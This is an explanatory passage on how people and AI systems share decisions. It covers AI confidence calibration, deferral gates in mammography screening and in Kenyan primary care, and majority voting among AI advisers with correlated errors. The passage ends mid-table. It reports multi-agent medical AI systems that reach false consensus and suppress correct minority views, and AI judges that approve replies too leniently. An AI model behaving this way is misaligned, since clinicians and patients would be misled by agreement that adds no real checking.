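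Larger models scored better than smaller ones from the same generation. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to save money by having a small model answer first and calling on a larger one when the small one is unsure. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A system that used this stated confidence to decide when to consult the larger model would miss almost every mistake.

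Other signals may work better. The same paper notes that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words separate right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the models so that their stated confidence matched this signal reduced the error considerably. But both methods need access to a model's inner workings, which companies often don't give their customers. Customers can instead ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, but this costs several times as much.

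The most practical remedy is to correct the model's stated confidence from outside, using past cases with known answers. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, accepts that this works but warns that a model's self-assessment gets worse when the cases change. A hospital would need to recheck the correction after buying a new scanner or updating its AI.

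### Learning to defer

Selective prediction is the simplest way to decide when a trained model should hand a case to someone else. The model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains when it isn't. Raising the threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more cases for a person to decide. The method ignores how accurate that person is, so it may hand over a case that the person is even less likely to get right.

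Learning to defer fills this gap by modelling the person too. Madras and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag gave it a sounder training method in 2020, according to the history in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026). A typical version works like this:

1. Researchers collect past cases, each with the correct answer and an expert's answer.
2. They train a system to predict the correct answer and also how likely the expert is to be right.
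3. For each new case, the system compares its confidence in its own best answer with the expert's estimated chance of being right.
4. If the expert's chance is higher, the expert decides the case. Otherwise the system's answer stands.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows that this comparison minimises errors when all errors are equally bad. The comparison is equivalent to the threshold rule when the expert takes over a case completely, because c(1 − i) + (1 − c)r is then the expert's chance of being right. With no cost, the rule is to consult whenever that chance is higher than c.

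The comparison fails if either estimate is badly off. An overconfident system keeps cases it should hand over, and one that overrates the expert hands over too many. Verma and Nalisnick addressed this in 2022 with a version that calibrates the decision to defer more accurately. The expert's skill may also change with training, fatigue or long use of the AI, which is the subject of *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

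A bigger limitation for second opinions is that each case goes entirely to the machine or entirely to the person. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, propose "learning to ask" instead. Their system has one model that works alone and another that also uses the expert's input, and it learns when to use the second. The expert can therefore contribute without replacing the model. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) leaves every decision to the person and has the system choose only what information to show. Noti and Chen's earlier work on when to give advice shares this aim.

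Pugnana and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and on records of real experts' answers. Such records are useful for comparing algorithms, but they can't show how people behave when a gate sends them cases or interrupts their work. Two gates in clinical use give better evidence of this.

### One radiologist or two in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial that used an AI's risk score to decide which mammograms needed the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 9 or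 less, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

The AI also helped the radiologists read the images. They saw the risk score from the start, and for scores of 8 or more the software could mark suspicious areas. They were instructed to read the image first and turn the marks on at the end.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
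| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

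ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial did establish what it set out to, which was that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than 20%.

The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. Radiologists may have caught them earlier, which could save lives, or some may never have caused any trouble. Hernström and colleagues point out that the additional cancers were mostly small and invasive, with no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, which is somewhat reassuring.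 Later screening rounds should make it clearer whether the additional cancers would have caused trouble.

The gate itself accounts for most of the saved work, but probably not for the additional cancers detected. Removing a second reader is unlikely to make screening more sensitive, so the scores and marks are a better explanation. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping to reduce false alarms on low-risk examinations and missed cancers on high-risk ones. To measure the gate's effect alone, a trial would have to give every examination the same AI support and randomise only the number of readers.

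Radiologists in the trial kept a good deal of independence. They were instructed to recall women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1% or so, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Interim results suggest that the gate sent second readers to the examinations more likely to contain cancer. Springer Medicine reports one cancer for every 14 examinations with a score of 10, while *Augmentation or erosion* gives a rate of 6.1 per 1,000, or one in 164, for the whole AI group at that point.

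Some cancers will have low scores, and earlier Norwegian data give a rough idea of how many of these a single reader might miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* looked at 949 cancers that ordinary double reading had found. The AI gave 880 of them its top score. The other 69 included 21 that only one of the two radiologists had marked as suspicious. If just one of those radiologists had read each examination, about half of the 21 would have been missed, or roughly 1% of all 949 cancers. That seems a small loss for nearly halving the work, particularly if the AI helps radiologists find more cancers in other examinations.

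The same AI gave its top score to only 40% of 305 interval cancers, so a gate of this kind would leave most of them with one reader. But standard double reading had also missed these cancers, so restoring the routine second reader would not help much.

A gate can also add checks where a programme already has two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which the AI sent high-scoring examinations to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them. This outperformed ordinary double reading, but it does not reduce the radiologists' routine reading.

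### Traffic lights in Kenya

In January 2025, Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, replaced its AI button with AI Consult, a new version of the tool that runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

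- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to read the advice.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

Clinicians can still leave their decision unchanged after a red alert. Penda set the boundaries between colours by writing instructions and examples for the model, not by choosing a number. For instance, missing vital signs trigger a red alert because it is hard to diagnose safely without them. The team relaxed the standard for medical histories after gaps in them caused too many pop-ups in early testing.

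Colours chosen this way may not match the real chance of an error. Korom and colleagues could test whether they did, because independent physicians had rated a random sample of visits. The table shows the share of visits with an error, by the last colour the tool produced for that part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
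| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours rank visits sensibly for history, diagnosis and treatment, but carry no information for tests. Even visits marked green had a one-in-three chance of a treatment error, so green does not reliably mean that all is well. Physicians who rated the same visit reached only fair agreement, and this noise probably makes the colours look less informative than they are.

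To measure AI Consult's effect, Penda randomly gave it to about half of its clinicians in a study of 39,849 visits in early 2025. For the other clinicians, it ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where clinicians had AI Consult. In absolute terms, it prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14.

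Those effects are large for a tool in everyday use, but OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it. The physicians also judged each visit from the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, with patients' health as its main outcome. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomised the 103 clinicians who treated them. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients in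 the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. Neither the raw nor the adjusted comparison shows that patients did better with AI.

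### Why didn't better decisions improve outcomes?

The most likely reason is that most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions clear up by themselves.

In the earlier Penda study, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI. In the later one, only 2.0% of control patients had a treatment failure. Even if treatment errors caused every failure, only about one error in 28 would lead to a failure. Preventing seven errors in every 100 visits would then lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%.

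The trial was far too small to detect that drop, because its designers had planned for a larger one, from 2% to 1%. Detecting the smaller drop would require about 140,000 patients, based on a standard sample-size formula and the same assumptions about how patients cluster by clinician. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, gives a similar figure, 139,000, in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

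Decisions may have improved less than the ratings suggest. In the randomised trial, an expert panel again preferred the records of clinicians with AI, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 70% higher. But the trial found no improvement in prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure or identifying malnourished children. Some of those comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real effect. Still, if AI Consult had improved care as much as it improved the notes, they might have shown some sign of it.

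The outcome measure may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. In the earlier study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they came for. A patient whose clinician correctly refuses an antibiotic may be less satisfied and come back. And 14 days is too short to see the benefits of treating conditions like high blood pressure.

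Finally, clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. Agweyu and colleagues had the expert panel review 1,000 red alerts, and the panel considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. The trial therefore tested the effect of letting clinicians use such a tool as they like, and can't show what would happen if they acted on every sound alert.

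### Alerts that people learn to ignore

Alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings when there are too many, limits how much a gate can gain from greater sensitivity. Suppose a tool gives 10 alerts per 100 visits, six of them about real problems, and clinicians act on 80%. They correct about five problems. A more sensitive setting gives 40 alerts, 12 of them about real problems. If clinicians now act on only 30%, they correct fewer than four problems and are interrupted four times as often.

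In the threshold rule, ignored alerts reduce r but don't reduce i or k by much, since even a dismissed alert takes a clinician's time. If r drops from 0.40 to 0.10 in the worked example, the threshold falls from 84% to 53%. A gate set correctly for attentive users would then interrupt inattentive ones far too often, which would probably make them even less attentive.

Penda's experience suggests that accurate alerts are not enough to prevent this. Korom and colleagues tracked how often the last alert in a visit was still red, usually a sign that the clinician had not fixed the problem. At first it was, in 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. The company's reviewers considered the red alerts good, so the main problem was that clinicians didn't see them, didn't read them or chose not to act. This was partly because the software had become too slow to respond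 in time. One infant died in this early period after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, and the researchers could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

Penda then made the software faster, appointed respected colleagues to coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The tool reduced treatment errors by about 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and by 13% afterwards. The randomised trial, by contrast, added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason the tool's effect on patients was hard to see.

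One risk of a target like this is that a clinician can turn a red alert green by rewording the notes without changing the treatment. But Penda's clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the problems that triggered alerts, which also left them with fewer alerts to read. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, and hardly changed among those without it.

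Even so, the tool interrupts clinicians often, showing a "safety-critical" pop-up in a third of visits. Some clinicians complained of too many prompts and of advice that kept changing. Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong.

Penda addressed this problem by adding the yellow bell, which offers advice without stopping anyone's work. Penda's first design had shown only red alerts. Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. She got a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

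## What does a majority vote of several advisers add?

When Penda's software raises a concern, the clinician gets one more opinion. An organisation could instead ask several advisers and take the majority answer. The decision-maker then doesn't have to judge which adviser is right, and the vote costs little when the advisers are AIs. Its value depends largely on how often the advisers make the same mistakes.

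### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published an essay on majority decisions. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

With five advisers, the majority is right when five, four or three of them are:

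0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 83.7%

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if independent advisers are each right more than half the time, the accuracy of their majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows. A larger panel makes the majority less accurate if each adviser is right less than half the time. For example, if each adviser is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time with three advisers and 32% with five.

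A plain vote also gives every adviser the same weight, so it underuses a particularly good one. If one adviser is right 95% of the time and two others are right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94.4% of the time, even with independent errors, which is slightly worse than asking only the best adviser.

### Larger panels look more divided

The theorem concerns the majority's answer, but a person who consults a panel may also see how the votes fell. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked out how often a panel of independent, equally accurate advisers would look divided. They count a panel as visibly split when at least two advisers are on each side, because one adviser's mistake can't explain such a split. If K is the number of advisers (at least four), p is the chance that each is right and q is 1 − p, then

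chance of a visible split = 1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the chance that at most one adviser is right and the chance that at most one is wrong. The table uses this formula and the jury theorem.

| Advisers | Majority right, each adviser 70% accurate | Visible split | Majority right, each adviser 90% accurate | Visible split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 0% | 97.2% | 0% |
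| 5 | 83.7% | 44% | 99.1% | 8% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80% | 99.9% | 23% |
| 14 | 93.8% | 95% | 99.99% | 42% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 99% | over 99.999% | 61% |

Twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time will almost never produce a wrong majority, yet they look divided 61% of the time. A visible split therefore doesn't mean the vote has failed.

In the 70% columns, the split becomes more likely than a correct majority at 14 advisers, but in the 90% columns it never does. Sasahara and colleagues prove that the boundary is an accuracy of 0.8. In a large panel where each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, each added adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly √(4pq) and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p. These factors are equal when p = 4q, or p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks faster than the chance of a wrong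 majority, and splits eventually become more likely than correct majorities. This happens at 6 advisers if each is right 60% of the time and at 32 if each is right 75% of the time.

The vote still works at the crossover, because a panel can be both split and right. A panel of 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate is both 89% of the time. The boundary is also hard to apply to a real panel, whose average accuracy usually mixes easy and hard questions. If advisers are 51% accurate on half the questions and 89% accurate on the other half, their average is still 70%, but a panel of 14 has a correct majority on only 76% of the questions and splits on 73%. The 4/5 figure is best treated as a result about an idealised panel, though it may help researchers choose panel sizes to test.

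### How much should a close vote lower trust?

A split is normal, but its size still carries information. For independent advisers of equal accuracy, the chance that the majority is right depends only on the margin d, the difference between the two sides' votes:

chance the majority is right = 1 / (1 + (q / p)ᵈ)

| Margin | Example votes | Each adviser 70% accurate | Each adviser 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
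| 1 | 2–1, 3–2 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 2–0, 8–6 | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 3–0, 4–1 | 92.7% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5–0 | 98.6% | over 99.99% |

If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, someone who hasn't seen their votes should expect the majority to be right 93.8% of the time. After an 8–6 vote, that estimate should fall to 84.5%, the same as if only two advisers had been asked and both had agreed. It is therefore sensible to trust the panel somewhat less after a close vote, but it would be a mistake to treat its advice as worthless.

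Whether to follow the majority also depends on the decision-maker's own accuracy. A person who is right 80% of the time, independently of the panel, has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. The odds that the 8–6 majority is right are 5.4 to 1, so if the person disagrees with it, the panel is right 58% of the time. The odds for a 3–2 majority are only 2.3 to 1. The panel would be right in 37% of those disagreements, so the same person should keep their own answer.

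### How people respond to a panel

Tsuchiya and Baba tested panels of AI advisers with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant judged 50 cases from one of three tasks: the income task described earlier, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or predicting whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o put their reasons into words, and participants saw the advisers' answers one after another.

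Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time. In the main study, 260 of them had a panel of one, three or five AIs. On the income task, people with three AIs averaged 73.7% right in their final answers, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, the median rose from about 64% to 68%. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task, but each group had only about 30 people, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

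The way the panel voted had a much larger effect than its size. The table gives the rates of useful switching (RAIR) and of keeping a correct first answer (RSR) with three AIs.

| Task | Panel | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Divided | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Divided | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
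| Dating | Divided | 37% | 65% |

On the income task, a unanimous panel led people to correct nine out of ten of their mistakes, but also to abandon almost four out of five of the right answers that it contradicted. In every row, RAIR and RSR add up to about 100%, as they do when people switch at a fixed rate. Unanimity seems to have made people switch more often without making them much better at choosing when to switch.

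Switching more can still improve accuracy if unanimous panels are right more often than divided ones. When participants initially disagreed with the panel in the income task, their final answers were right 57% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 51% if it was divided. The differences in the other two tasks were in the same direction but could be due to chance.

People's confidence also depended on whether the panel agreed. On the income task, it rose from 3.9 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 6 after a unanimous vote. After a divided vote, it fell from 3.5 to 3.3, even though the advice had made people more accurate.

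With five AIs, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch their answers on the reoffending and dating tasks, but their accuracy still improved after a 4–1 vote. It did not improve after a 3–2 vote, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion and information overload. The margin formula suggests a simpler reason. A 3–2 vote among AIs that are each 70% accurate is no more likely to be right than one such AI, so people who were already right 64% of the time had little to gain from it.

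Some participants treated the majority as evidence, which psychologists call informational conformity. Others described something more like social pressure, which is called normative conformity. One said of a panel majority, "I felt I had to go along." The classic demonstration is Solomon Asch's experiment from the 1950s, in which people gave an obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials when everyone else in the room had given it first.

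The evidence that AI panels exert social pressure is weak. Tsuchiya and Baba correlated how often people switched with how much pressure they reported and how intelligent they thought the AIs were. Three of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. In a second study, 88 people saw three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style, and their accuracy and reliance on the panel were much the same as with plain AIs.

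### What shared mistakes do to a vote

The jury theorem fails when advisers tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose three AIs each answer 9,000 of 10,000 cases correctly. In the first version, their errors are independent. In the second, all three get the same 500 cases wrong, and each AI's other 500 errors fall independently among the remaining 9,500 cases.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Half of each AI's errors shared |
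|---|---|---|
| All three right | 7,290 | 8,078 |
| Two right, one wrong | 2,430 | 1,346 |
| One right, two wrong | 270 | 75 |
| All three wrong | 10 | 501 |
| Majority right | 9,720 | 9,424 |

The shared errors roughly double the number of wrong majorities, from 280 to 576. With five AIs, wrong majorities fall to 86 if the errors are independent, but only to 513 if half are shared. Adding more AIs of this kind could not bring the total below 500.

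Shared errors also make agreement a less reliable sign that the AIs are right. When the errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 99.9% of the time and a 2–1 verdict 90% of the time. When half are shared, the three AIs agree more often, but their unanimous verdicts are right only 94.2% of the time, slightly less often than their 2–1 verdicts (94.7%). Someone who double-checked only the split verdicts would then, if anything, be checking the wrong cases.

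Sasahara and colleagues simulated the same problem in panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. With independent errors, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. A modest correlation (0.2 in the simulation's underlying variables) raised this to about one in 2,000, and a stronger one (0.5) to one in 66. The share of visible splits fell from 95% with independent errors to 82.5% with the modest correlation and 63% with the stronger one. If a panel splits less often than independent advisers would, its members might therefore be making the same mistakes, although easy questions or unequal advisers could also explain it.

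A majority vote can be more accurate when advisers' errors are correlated than when they are independent. Sasahara and colleagues give an example with three advisers who are each 70% accurate. All three are right on half the questions, two are right on 30%, and none is right on the remaining 20%. Their errors are strongly correlated, but the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% under independence. Two-thirds of the errors fall on the questions that all three get wrong, and the rest occur one at a time, so the other two advisers outvote them.

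### How alike are AI models' mistakes?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent advisers a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Kohli gave nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to about 2.6.

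The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, and when they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8% on this dataset and beat the panel on two others. Giving more weight to better models closed at most 11% of the gap.

The test took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, and Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagree, so some of the models' shared "mistakes" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. That objection is weaker for mathematics, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found shared failures there too. Its panel had 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) all of them failed.

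If all the advisers are wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, a vote that selects one of their answers can be right on at most 94.8%. Chen also shows that knowing how often pairs of models fail together isn't enough to determine this ceiling. The correlations between pairs implied that all 67 models would fail on about 2% of the problems, less than half the real rate. An organisation would do better to test its whole panel on cases with known answers and count the ones that every model gets wrong.

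On most questions, at least one model answers correctly, but the majority may still be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors probably explain much of the vote's poor result, but an unweighted vote also lets weaker models outvote the best one.

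Choosing AIs from different companies seems an obvious remedy. To see how much it could help, take two advisers with error rates e₁ and e₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this standard formula:

share of cases both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Two advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong on 1% of cases if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true-or-false claims. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, they found an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. At those correlations, the two advisers would both be wrong on 4.2% of cases if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families. Mixing families therefore removes only about a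 quarter of the excess over 1%.

The benefit was even less reliable in practice. With that method, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of the false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families made no clear difference. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, mostly because some models were much more accurate than others. For an organisation choosing a second AI, accuracy therefore matters more than who made it.

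Using better models may not solve the problem of shared errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. These models make fewer mistakes, so they may still share fewer, but a vote would correct a smaller proportion of the mistakes they do make.

A panel can also consist of one model that answers the same question many times. Even if no answer influences another, they all come from the same knowledge and misconceptions. If the model has less than a 50% chance of being right on a question, asking it more times makes a wrong majority more likely. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 50 answers to each graduate-level science question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and agreement was a better guide to correctness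 for some other models. But Ding also found signs that GPT and Claude models shared some of their confident mistakes.

### Agreement without independent checking

In all these tests, the models answered separately. Some medical AI systems instead give several AI agents roles such as specialist or reviewer, have them discuss a case, and combine their views into one answer. This resembles a hospital case conference, so a clinician might reasonably assume the agents have checked one another's work.

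Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, tested that assumption on six such systems over 14,400 runs. They used another AI to look for ten kinds of failure in the discussions. In 98.4% of cases, agents repeated their initial views when they should have gone back to the evidence. In 28.8%, an agent's assigned authority distorted the final reasoning, and in 5.1%, a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view. Discussion improved accuracy in some settings but often reduced it when the underlying model was strong.

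Early mistakes could spread through the discussion. In one case, an agent looking at a tissue image chose the correct answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp, and the later discussion built on this misreading. In 16.6% of cases, at least one agent made an unsupported claim about the facts or the image. If other agents take such a claim from the first one, their agreement adds no evidence for it.

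These rates are approximate because an AI did the auditing. Medical experts reviewed 200 of the failures it flagged and rejected 48. They also found 6 failures among 200 cases it had cleared. Even if a quarter of the flagged repetition was harmless, the agents would still have repeated themselves without rechecking the evidence in most cases.

Separate voting avoids this kind of influence, but it can't cancel out a bias that all the advisers share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut the second half of the last message from 50 health conversations and had four AI models reply. Four AI judges from different companies then assessed whether each reply showed appropriate caution about the missing information. In a sample of 50 replies, the judges unanimously approved 31. Two independent clinicians assessed the same replies without seeing the AIs' verdicts.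 One approved 74% of those 31 and the other approved 84%.

The clinicians agreed with each other on only 74% of the full sample, so some of the gap reflects ordinary differences of opinion. It is more worrying that all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5, for example, approved 17 replies that this clinician rejected and rejected only one that the clinician approved. Adding a fifth judge with the same tendency would not fix this.

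Unanimity was still informative. When only two or three of the four judges approved a reply, the stricter clinician approved it at most a third of the time, though these results come from only ten replies. Zhu and colleagues recommend that clinicians treat a unanimous AI recommendation as a hypothesis to check, which seems reasonable because nobody has measured how often unanimous verdicts are wrong.

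### What should the decision-maker see?

A system that consults several AIs can show everything they said or only a summary. Researchers have tested few of the possible displays and have rarely compared them with one another.

| Display | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every AI's verdict and reasons | Tested by Tsuchiya and Baba against a single AI |
| The majority verdict alone | Not compared with a visible vote in the studies discussed here |
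| The verdicts, vote margin and estimated confidence | Proposed by Sasahara and colleagues |
| A dissenting AI's reasons | Tested by Reingold and colleagues on deceptive reviews |
| A combined answer, with the full panel available | Proposed by Sasahara and colleagues |
| A summary after the AIs have debated | Proposed by Tsuchiya and Baba |

Showing only the majority verdict keeps the advice simple. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which simple rules such as averaging or voting usually did better than people who chose among the same advice for themselves. If the AIs are accurate and their errors are fairly independent, extra detail may mostly give people reasons to reject a good answer. However, showing only the verdict hides whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2, and when each AI is right 70% of the time, a 5–0 verdict is much more likely to be correct.

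The vote count restores that information, but people may read too much into it, as they did with agreeing partial verdicts in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. The count would be more useful alongside a record of how often past votes with the same split were right. In the example with shared errors, such a record would show that 3–0 and 2–1 votes were about equally reliable, which people couldn't learn from the count alone or from a formula that assumes the advisers' errors are independent.

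*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) provides direct evidence for showing a dissenter's reasons. When participants tried to identify deceptive reviews with an AI's help, seeing an explanation from a model that disagreed reduced over-reliance without reducing overall accuracy. Reasons may give people something to check, unlike a bare dissenting vote. But the study used one task, older models and a single dissenting explanation rather than a panel of arguments. Mishra and colleagues also cite a result from Reingold's group that adding details about each model to a simple signal of disagreement could increase over-reliance.

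A debate among the AIs could spare the decision-maker from comparing five sets of reasons. The audit by Zhu and colleagues gives reason for caution, because the AIs may abandon a correct minority view during the debate, before anyone sees it. Recording each AI's first vote would at least preserve the original disagreement, for the same reason that it helps to record a person's first answer. An organisation could then have a person settle the divided cases.

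Sasahara and colleagues suggest that any summary should still show a minority's warning if it concerns a serious risk. In the lung-clot example, missing a clot was so harmful that a radiologist should act on any chance of one above 10%. Suppose the chance of a clot was 50% before the vote, and five independent AIs, each right 70% of the time, vote 3–2 that there isn't one. The chance falls only to 30%, so the radiologist should act on the minority's warning even though the majority is probably right.

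## Who should settle it when a person and an AI disagree?

A vote among several AIs produces a single answer, but the decision-maker may still disagree with it. An organisation can then settle the matter by one of four rules:

- The person decides. Penda's clinicians and the bail judges worked this way, since they could override the AI whenever they liked.
- The AI's answer stands.
- The more cautious answer wins. In cancer screening, this means recalling a woman for more tests if either the radiologist or the AI flags her mammogram.
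- A second person breaks the tie.

When a person and an AI disagree, the cautious choice depends on which mistake is worse. An investor who fears bad deals more than missed ones might buy only if both advisers say yes. In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations where one approval is enough, which they called polyarchies, with hierarchies, where everyone must approve.

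To compare the rules, suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 cases in the running example need action, as a cancer would. The person is right on 80% of the cases that need action and 80% of those that don't, the AI is right on 90% of each group, and all errors are independent.

| Rule | Cases missed | False alarms | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's first answer stands | 200 | 1,800 | 8,000 |
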